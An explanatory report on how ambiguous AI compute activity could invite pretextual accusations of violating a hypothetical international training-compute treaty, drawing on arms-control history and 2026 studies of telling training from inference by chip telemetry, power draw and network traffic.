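# Ambiguous AI activity and pretextual accusations of treaty violation

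## What would an AI treaty limit, and what is a pretextual accusation?

An AI agreement is a binding deal between states that limits some AI activity, such as training very large models, or requires them to disclose it. A state makes a pretextual accusation when it accuses another of a violation for some purpose other than securing compliance, without believing the accusation or without caring whether it is true. AI agreements would be exposed to such accusations because the outward signs of a breach, such as chip purchases, heavy electricity use and busy data centers, are also signs of ordinary commercial computing.

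No treaty that limits the training of AI models, or makes states declare it, is in force. Western governments have signed a binding treaty on AI, but its core terms are broad principles that each signatory interprets for itself, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. China did not take part. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for talks on AI risks, but analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was still unlikely any time soon (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding covers the military use of AI and does not limit the training of new systems.

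Stricter limits exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight that spell out how states would check and enforce the rules. One of them, the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training.

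### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters by training the model. They run examples through it, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this many times. Training covers any computation that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, a later and usually smaller round of adjustment. Inference is computation that runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question, without changing the parameters.

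Both jobs consist mostly of vast amounts of simple arithmetic. AI chips carry out many of these operations at once. Operators install thousands of the chips in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Specialists use "compute" to mean both the chips' processing capacity and the amount of calculation they perform, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

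A rule about training needs a figure in FLOP, and *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses 10²² and 10²⁴ as dividing lines. A chip that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand such chips working together would need 29 days, and ten thousand would need just under three.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification paper states. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.) A count of a state's chips therefore gives an upper bound on the training it could do with them, but no information about whether it is doing any.

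### Why the proposals count computation

A treaty limit on dangerous capabilities would address what alarms governments about AI models, but it would be hard to verify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) considered a rule of roughly this sort, under which an international body would approve a structured argument that a system is safe. They judged the field's understanding of safety too undeveloped to support such a rule and turned to limits on training compute instead. Capability tests are also immature, and in 2026 MIRI's view was that capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can't prove in the same way that it lacks one.

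Compute is easier to control than the other two main ingredients of a model, data and algorithms. Those are information, which anyone with access can copy, while chips are physical objects that few firms make. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and so can leave evidence before the model is finished.

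The stock of chips is also finite, so a state can account for how its chips are used. If it owns a million known chips and can show what 950,000 of them did last month, any secret project on known chips could have used at most 50,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its whole scheme on this kind of accounting, on the ground that it is less intrusive than tracking other resources such as electricity or algorithms. The method fails if there are uncounted chips, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret production would cause this problem.

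Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and a developer can improve a finished model's answers without new training by letting it compute for longer at inference. Daley accepts this and describes the target of such a rule as a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A state can therefore keep every training run under the limit and still unveil a model that surprises its rival, and the rival may mistake good engineering for cheating.

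### The reference rule

Daley, who is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, works through an imagined deal between the United States and China. In slightly simplified form it makes a convenient fixed example:

*Two states agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Undeclared runs above that amount are banned.*

Daley's fuller version also requires monitoring of the declared runs. Both sides may train models as large as they like, provided they give warning. He acknowledges that the bargain appeals only if both governments expect the race to continue and would rather avoid surprises. A state that expected a secret lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar scheme, under discussion among computer scientists, in which developers would notify a government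 or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for that notice before granting access.

To show a breach of the reference rule, an accuser must establish that the chips were training a model, that the run exceeded the threshold, and that the state failed to declare it. Only the last is easy to establish, since each party holds the other's declarations. For the other two, the accuser can use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, or rely on the accused state to cooperate by providing records and allowing inspections. Harack and colleagues conclude that observation without cooperation cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on AI, because rivals cannot dependably see what is happening on each other's chips. The accused state can open its declared runs to inspection, but it has no comparable way to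 show that no other run took place anywhere on its territory.

### Four kinds of accusation

An accusation of violation is one party's statement that another has broken an obligation under the agreement. The obligation has to exist, but accusers sometimes cite ones that don't. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his assistant secretary Richard Perle, who opposed Ronald Reagan's pursuit of arms treaties, had lists of Soviet violations published. According to the Stimson Center's *Crime and Punishment*, the largest group of items concerned provisions that the United States had wanted but the Soviet Union had never accepted.

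Accusations that do concern a real obligation differ in whether they are correct and in what the accuser wants from them.

| Kind | Is the charge correct? | Accuser's attitude | Accuser's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Believes it | Compliance |
| Mistaken | No | Believes it | Compliance |
| Opportunistic | Yes, or unproven | Indifferent to whether it is true | Some other end |
| Knowingly false | No | Knows it is false | Some other end |

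Opportunistic and knowingly false accusations are both pretextual. An accusation is harder to classify when the accuser sincerely suspects a breach and also finds the suspicion useful. A workable test is to treat the accusation as earnest if convincing proof of innocence, or a prompt return to compliance, would end the matter. If the accuser would press on regardless, the accusation is a pretext because the suspicion, though sincere, isn't the reason for it.

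The Reagan-era lists contained several kinds of accusation. The Soviet Union had built a large radar deep in its interior, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it only on the periphery, and had flouted the Biological Weapons Convention. Those charges were correct, but if the Stimson Center is right about why Weinberger and Perle publicized them, they were also opportunistic. Other charges, about nuclear testing, turned out to be wrong once intrusive monitoring was possible, and officials who believed them were mistaken. The clearest example of a knowingly false charge is the more recent set of Russian stories about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which a paper published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington treats as disinformation that damaged trust in the Biological Weapons Convention.

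The word "pretextual" therefore describes the accuser's purpose, not whether the charge is true. The radar was in the wrong place regardless of what Weinberger hoped to gain by talking about it. Likewise, disproving a charge does not show that the accuser acted in bad faith.

Outsiders can sometimes recognize a true accusation, such as when inspectors find a prohibited radar. But until someone establishes the facts, mistaken, opportunistic and knowingly false accusations look much alike, because in each case an official announces that intelligence points to a breach. They differ in what the accuser believes and wants. Governments have both good and bad reasons for keeping the underlying intelligence secret, and officials within one government may have different motives for backing the same statement.

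The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which barred American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, shows how differently observers can explain the same treaty dispute. Brookings' *Allegations of Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Violations* called an early charge against Russia baseless and complained that the congressman behind it had never specified the violation. When reports of illegal cruise missile tests followed, an analyst in The American Conservative attributed them to alliance and domestic politics. A later article in the same magazine blamed intelligence officials for treating uncorroborated suspicion as a finding. The CSIS paper, by contrast, counts Russian disinformation among the influences on the treaty's collapse.

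### What an accuser can gain

At least five ends other than compliance can make an accusation worth the trouble:

- A state that wants to leave an agreement can present its exit as a response to cheating; Persbo, in *Will the Trump administration's accusations doom the nuclear test ban treaty?*, thought US charges about testing probably untrue but a "convenient pretext" for officials who wanted to withdraw the American signature.
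- A charge can justify sanctions that the accuser wanted anyway, and the treaty itself may supply them, since Daley's suggested penalties for a breach include suspending access to markets.
- An accusation can force an inspection that doubles as espionage, a worry that already hung over the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.
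- Politicians can use a charge against opponents at home, as some members of Congress did when, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they cited doubts about Russian compliance as a reason not to seek the further nuclear cuts that Barack Obama wanted.
- A government that fears a rival's growing power may want grounds for using force, and Harack and colleagues count preventive war, meaning an attack to forestall such a shift, among the dangers of an AI race.

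### Two invented cases

Suppose the reference rule is in force between two states, Aland and Borland, with the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Aland's satellites detect a new data center in Borland that has run at full power for six weeks. Analysts estimate that it holds ten thousand chips, enough to cross the threshold in three days, and Borland has declared nothing. In fact, the data center runs inference for a popular coding assistant, which the rule does not cover. Aland's government believes it has found a breach and accuses Borland, but drops this mistaken accusation after requesting and receiving records.

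In another version of this case, the satellite images are the same, but a different Aland government has already decided to quit the agreement. Its analysts say the odds of a breach are about even, and it does not ask for a firmer estimate. It announces the violation and its withdrawal on the same afternoon and turns down Borland's offer of a visit. This accusation is opportunistic, and would be even if the data center had been training a model. If the analysts had reported that the data center was certainly running the coding assistant, the same accusation would have been knowingly false.

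In the other case, Borland has cheated. It split the training of one model across three sites, each of which performed 4 × 10²³ operations. No single site reached the threshold, but their total exceeded it by 20%. Aland has known this for a year but makes the accusation only in the week that Borland refuses a trade concession. It privately lets Borland know that it would drop the accusation in return for the concession. The accusation is both correct and pretextual. Aland's conduct does not excuse the run, and Borland still owes an explanation for it.

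Even this case is open to argument. Daley asks how a treaty should add up the parts of a run that a state has split across several sites. If the treaty between Aland and Borland does not cover this, Borland can claim that it made three small runs and broke no rule. Aland's year of silence does not prove bad faith either, since a government may withhold evidence to protect the spy who supplied it. Only the private offer reveals Aland's bad faith, and an outsider would not see that offer.

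## Why is it cheap to accuse when activity is ambiguous?

Ambiguity lets a government accuse a rival at little risk if three premises hold: permitted and banned computing look alike from outside, the accused state cannot quickly disprove a charge, and an unrefuted charge still brings the accuser something it wanted, such as an excuse to leave the agreement. Each premise is partly true, to a degree that depends on the technology and on what the agreement obliges states to show one another.

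### When an accusation pays

Let B be the benefit an accuser gets from making a charge, C the cost it bears if someone refutes the charge, and r the chance that a refutation comes in time to matter. Accusing pays if

B > r × C

Suppose B is 10 and C is 40. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. If r is 0.5, the expected loss is 20, which leaves the accuser with a net loss of 10. If r is 0.1, the expected loss is 4, which leaves a net gain of 6. The accuser breaks even when r is 0.25.

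The formula assumes that the accuser keeps its benefit, B, even after a refutation. That fits a government that wanted to quit an agreement and has already quit. A government that wanted sanctions might lose them after a refutation, so it would get B only if no refutation came. In that case, the break-even chance of refutation falls to 0.20.

Ambiguity affects all three terms. It lowers r, because the accused finds it harder to clear itself. It probably lowers C as well, because an accuser caught making a false claim can say it made an honest mistake. If that excuse cuts C from 40 to 15, the accuser still gains on balance even when r is 0.5. But ambiguity can also reduce B. An audience that knows how many innocent data centers look suspicious may dismiss the charge, and if B falls to 5 while C stays at 40, an accuser facing an r of 0.1 gains only 1. Ambiguity therefore helps an accuser most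 when its audience does not know or care how weak the evidence is.

### How alike permitted and banned activity look

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how fast they could convert it between uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Outsiders need more monitoring to detect a breach when distinguishability is low, and monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

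Their survey of 24 weapons technologies found that the combination of the two properties went a long way toward explaining what states could agree on:

| Military and civilian uses | Spread of the technology | Examples | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Niche | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | Warships, aircraft | Agreements with little or restricted inspection |
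| Hard to tell apart | Niche | Production of nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites | Almost no agreements |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted inspectors at both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch pads, and American negotiators dropped the demand.

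When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom row, and they expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. Their categories need some adjustment for the reference rule, which applies whether a training run's purpose is military or civilian. A company could break the rule by training a shopping assistant, while an army could run a finished targeting model and still comply. An observer must therefore distinguish large-scale training from every other use of chips.

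Daley judges that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a silo, but its work is harder to identify, just as it is hard to tell whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, since one cluster of chips may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

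Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but expect five years of serious effort to change that, mainly through special hardware installed alongside the chips. If they are right, permitted and banned computing look alike partly because of how states build data centers, as was once true of rockets. For now, though, the two still look alike to an observer who has only outside signs.

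### Why the accused does not simply open its doors

An innocent state could in principle refute an accusation by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why it may refuse. They model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. An agreement between them is possible only if monitoring is likely enough to expose cheating that it deters it, but reveals so little else that the monitoring state would not do better to use what it learned to attack.

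Suppose, with invented figures, that deterring cheating requires at least a 70% chance of detection. If monitoring would expose too many military secrets only above 80%, the two states can agree on a level between 70% and 80%. If it would expose too many above 60%, no level is acceptable to both. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They show that without this trade-off some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could keep allowing more access until its rival was satisfied.

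Coe and Vaynman's main modern case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept outsiders suspicious and, in their account, contributed to the 2003 war. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of guilt, though an accuser can easily present it as strong evidence.

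The owner of an AI data center would have similar reasons to hesitate. According to Daley, a monitor checking a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its research. Borland, the accused state in the invented cases above, might be running only a coding assistant in its new data center and still not want Aland's inspectors to see how.

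In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but can never raise a false alarm, so a mistaken accusation cannot occur. The model explains why an innocent state might turn inspectors away, but not how often such a state would be accused. It also concerns whether states reach an agreement in the first place. Two states that had signed the reference rule would presumably have accepted some monitoring already, and the accused state would have at least that monitoring to help clear its name.

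Coe and Vaynman also point out that a state that publishes evidence of cheating may lose its ability to catch the next case and may weaken other states' reasons to comply. An honest accuser with a well-placed source has to weigh the risk of losing it, while an accuser who relies on commercial satellite pictures and insinuation has no source to lose. In this respect, the weaker charge is less risky to make.

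### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s show how many suspicious events an agreement can leave unexplained. Seismologists could detect underground shocks in the Soviet Union but could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. In February 1963 William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified, suspect events there each year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. He thought other information might eliminate as many as half.

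That would have left 20 to 25 events a year. The seven annual inspections Washington wanted would have covered about a third of them, and the three Moscow had offered about an eighth. Either way, a government looking for a grievance would have had a dozen or more unexplained tremors to choose from each year.

Neither number came from seismology. In 1960 the United States had suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Late in 1962, Soviet officials left two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the Americans would accept two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official history, adds that Nikita Khrushchev considered anything above three equivalent to spying. In the State Department's *Memorandum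 of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argues that Washington could not have halved its figure if the original had had any basis.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) saw little reason to doubt the good faith of either the American or the Soviet government. The Americans considered a promise to disarm without controls an empty gesture, while the Soviets thought controls without disarmament amounted to espionage.

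On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The negotiators then left out underground tests, which outsiders could not check, and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. The same solution would leave the reference rule with little to cover, because it applies to computation that outsiders cannot see.

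### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Since no monitoring system removes all doubt, someone has to decide how much is tolerable. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) argues that this decision is political, citing how often the American standard changed. In the first decade of the Cold War, opponents of arms control demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, supporters of limited treaties settled for "adequate" verification, which would deter any militarily significant violation or reveal it in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a stricter test that Gallagher considers close to the old demand for perfection.

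Even the meaning of "effective" changed. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for Reagan, defined it as the ability to detect a militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side any benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added the ability to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk, as New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. A treaty that passed Nitze's test could fail Baker's without any change in the instruments or in Soviet behavior.

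AMC Insights (2026) found a looser version of this pattern across many treaties. It scored the intensity of each treaty's verification, and treaties on high-risk subjects averaged about 14 points higher than those on low-risk subjects. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. Politics explained such exceptions better than risk did.

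Science still sets some limits. Instruments can detect signals only down to a certain size, and every method of evasion has drawbacks. The dispute over test-ban cheating was partly about one method, exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. Daley recounts that the effect was real, but judging whether a state could use it secretly required guesses about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the guesses that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

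*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that some opponents went further, misrepresenting the uncertainty in American monitoring and then calling it a fatal flaw, which delayed progress toward a complete ban. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) likewise found that players who did not want serious arms control made the real difficulties of verification worse in order to block it. These cases concern doubts about whether a treaty could work more than charges that somebody had broken one, but they show that doubt can be useful to those who spread it even if nobody proves anything.

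Voters and legislators can rarely settle such arguments for themselves. *Politics of verification*, a Cold War paper, noted that opponents of arms control drew up long lists of Soviet violations while supporters boasted that satellites could read Soviet license plates. According to the paper, both sides exaggerated, but the public had few facts to judge them by because nearly all the relevant information was secret.

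Daley's own argument is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its critics abroad use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis by AI may not help, and can even leave less room for agreement, because software that can detect a hidden training run from limited data can also work out a laboratory's schedule of experiments from the same data.

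Daley does not measure how strong this cycle is, and the history of nuclear testing shows that states can break it. Between 1982 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how two nuclear testing treaties would be verified. According to Van Der Vink and Paine, the talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. Refuting the accusations took most of a decade, but a state accused of an undeclared training run that takes weeks would need to refute the charge much sooner.

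### The aluminum tubes

A well-known dispute over an ambiguous purchase began in 2001, when Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes and a shipment was stopped in Jordan. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, citing the hard alloy, the exacting specifications and the secrecy of the deal. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited for centrifuges and noticed that they matched the casing of an artillery rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists.

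The official intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and recorded the dissents. Public statements were often less careful. In September 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did admit to the UN Security Council in February 2003 that experts disagreed, but said he thought the tubes were for centrifuges.

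On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, also concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

Much of this looks like honest error. Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before 1991, and the CIA's analysts had settled on centrifuges well before the public campaign for war. Coe and Vaynman note that the broader American belief in Iraqi weapons programs rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence surprised no one. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no sign that political pressure changed the analysts' conclusions.

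The case for pretext depends on how officials used those conclusions. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that officials' statements on Iraq's nuclear program had generally matched the intelligence estimates but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed. The administration also maintained its accusation after ElBaradei's report, which counts against it under the earlier test of whether convincing proof of innocence would have ended the matter. But an official who remembered that Iraq had fooled inspectors before could sincerely have found the report unconvincing. The analysts may also have been mistaken while some of the people quoting them were opportunistic.

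A competent international body publicly answered the charge about the tubes before the war, but it made no difference. So r in the inequality has to mean the chance that a refutation arrives in time and that the people who matter accept it. That chance may be small for a state with a record of cheating, even if its evidence is good.

### Reasons to think accusing is expensive

A false charge can damage the accuser's credibility for years. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action against Syria for using chemical weapons. He conceded that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. The damage from the 2003 claims about Iraqi weapons fell on a different leader ten years later, and on a charge that was far better founded. A government that expects to be out of office before such damage appears may disregard much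 of it.

States can also leave agreements without accusing anyone. The 1963 test ban has a withdrawal clause, which the United States obtained by giving up a provision for peaceful explosions. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without having to show that Russia had broken it. When a state can already leave legally, it doesn't need an accusation, but one may still help. Gallagher notes that Bush gave notice soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, knowing that Congress, Russia and America's allies would not want a fight then. A leader without such a moment might find an accusation of cheating useful.

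An accuser doesn't need a treaty either. In 1961, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was secretly breaking a moratorium on nuclear tests, though the two countries had no test ban treaty. Today the United States and China accuse each other over chips without having an AI agreement. An agreement would make an accusation more useful to the accuser, because "violation" is a legal term that can justify sanctions or withdrawal. It would also give the accused records, inspections and a forum in which to present them. Suppose that, without an agreement, an accusation brings a benefit of 4 and has a 0.05 chance of being refuted. If C, the accuser's loss when refuted, is 40, the accuser gains 2 on average. If an agreement raises the benefit to 10 and the chance of refutation only to 0.1, the gain rises to 6. If it raises the chance to 0.3, the accuser loses 2 and would do better to keep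 quiet.

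## Can an outsider tell AI training from inference?

An observer with instruments beside the chips can usually tell training from inference if the operator is running ordinary jobs and not trying to hide them. Most of the signs that distinguish the two can't be detected from outside the building, so an observer in another country usually can't tell. Some newer ways of making models also combine training with so much inference that even someone who could see everything might not know how to classify the work.

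### How the two jobs work

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the error in its predictions.
2. In the backward pass, they work back from the error to compute a gradient for every parameter, which is a number showing how a change in that parameter would affect the error.
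3. If several machines hold copies of the model and have processed different text, they exchange their gradients and average them, so that all the copies stay the same.
4. In the optimizer update, the chips use the averaged gradients to adjust the parameters.

Inference needs only the forward pass. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes how the model first processes the whole prompt and produces one token, then generates the rest of its answer one token at a time. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Generating an answer mostly keeps its memory busy, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each new token.

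These differences leave several physical signs. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as running inference on it. That ratio is of little use to an observer who sees only an electricity reading, because they don't know how many tokens the chip processed. If inference on one token takes one unit of work, a chip that has done 300 units may have trained on 100 tokens or run inference on 300.

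The timing of the chip's work is more informative. Each training step includes an optimizer update, during which the chip mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips. Inference is less regular because it depends on when customers send requests. Training also uses memory differently, since the chip has to store gradients as well as the model.

Training and inference differ most in the traffic between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is about 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, and each machine sends one set and receives another in every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic is roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. For inference, they assume a machine with 72 chips that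 each handle 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that machine needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second. Training therefore needs around 100,000 times as much traffic, and would still need around 1,000 times as much if that ratio were too high by a factor of 100.

The gap in data traffic between training and inference exists only between machines, or groups of machines, that hold separate copies of the model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so dozens of chips may share a single copy, and they exchange a lot of data during both training and inference. An observer has to know which chips share a copy to measure the traffic between copies.

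### Reading the chip's own counters

Three studies published in 2026 each tested how well a different one of these signs works in practice. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters built into Nvidia chips to record nine quantities once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Its 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to data-center machines with eight chips each. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program then learned to sort 30-second stretches of readings into training and everything else.

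The program sorted 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training. At that false-positive rate, false alarms add up across thousands of chips.

The program did better on unfamiliar hardware when it had been trained on more kinds of chips. When trained on only one kind of consumer chip, it often scored below 50% on data-center chips, but when trained on eight chip models, it scored above 99% on the ninth. Inspectors who trained it on a varied collection of Nvidia chips could therefore probably use it on a new Nvidia model. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips, so their result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a Chinese data center full of Huawei hardware.

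The tests also used only single machines with at most eight chips, whereas the largest models need many machines. They did not include a service that answers many users at once, which is a serious gap for the dispute between Aland and Borland because Borland's coding assistant is such a service.

The false-positive rate depends partly on a threshold that the program's user chooses. The program estimates the probability that each stretch is training, and raises an alarm if the probability is above the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for secret runs to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to accept fewer, to avoid flagging its customers. A government looking for a pretext would also have a reason to set the threshold low, and could truthfully say that it had used a published test.

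### Measuring the current

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 openly available models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update stood out most clearly. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples per second.

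The test used only one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and its inference jobs read prompts without generating answers. Every recording of training contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a very large model takes ten seconds per step, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, about half of all five-second recordings would miss the update. Longer recordings would solve that problem, but nobody has shown that the dip is as clear on a cluster of thousands of chips.

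*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that inspectors could avoid having to recognize training by recording the power signature of approved jobs and later looking for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a very small model. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

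The method depends on a complete list of declared jobs. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors can make such an omission in good faith, and an operator who forgot to mention a routine job would appear to be cheating almost continuously while it ran. But this kind of fault is easy to notice, and the two sides could fix it by recording the missing job, if both wanted the alarms to stop.

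### Watching the network

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Two training jobs produced a steady 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. A text model answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would make large training runs impractically slow but still allow inference.

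Image generation was one of two innocent activities that caused difficulty. It produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second at only one request every two seconds. The researchers conclude that a limit should be set according to the number of requests a site handles and the size of its outputs. An image service would need a looser limit than a text service, so the other side would have to know which kind of service the site was running.

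Loading a model onto the machines exceeded the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, a 671-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take more than 15 days to load, so no operator could work under the limit without exceptions. Unlike training, loading is occasional and sends data in only one direction, so a treaty could allow for it. But an accuser who had only the day's total traffic might not be able to tell a product launch from a training run.

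The researchers call their work a prototype. The operator installs and runs the monitor and could falsify its reports. The researchers did not test the monitor on reinforcement learning, scientific computing or low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters and so sends less data between machines.

The researchers behind this work have a stake in its success. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants an agreement that could halt AI development, and MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin. But they are open about the limits of their tests, and Gargiulo and Kulp reached a similar accuracy with a different instrument. Deliberate disguise makes such tests less accurate, by widely varying amounts. Still, there is fairly strong evidence that training and inference look different at close range when honest operators run common jobs.

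### Innocent jobs that resemble a breach

Fine-tuning is the simplest case because it is training. A detector that flags it as training is correct, but the reference rule permits undeclared fine-tuning below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 1% of the compute used in the original training, and it is below the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in the dispute between Aland and Borland. Laboratories also use many of their chips for experiments, which can include small training runs that never lead to a product.

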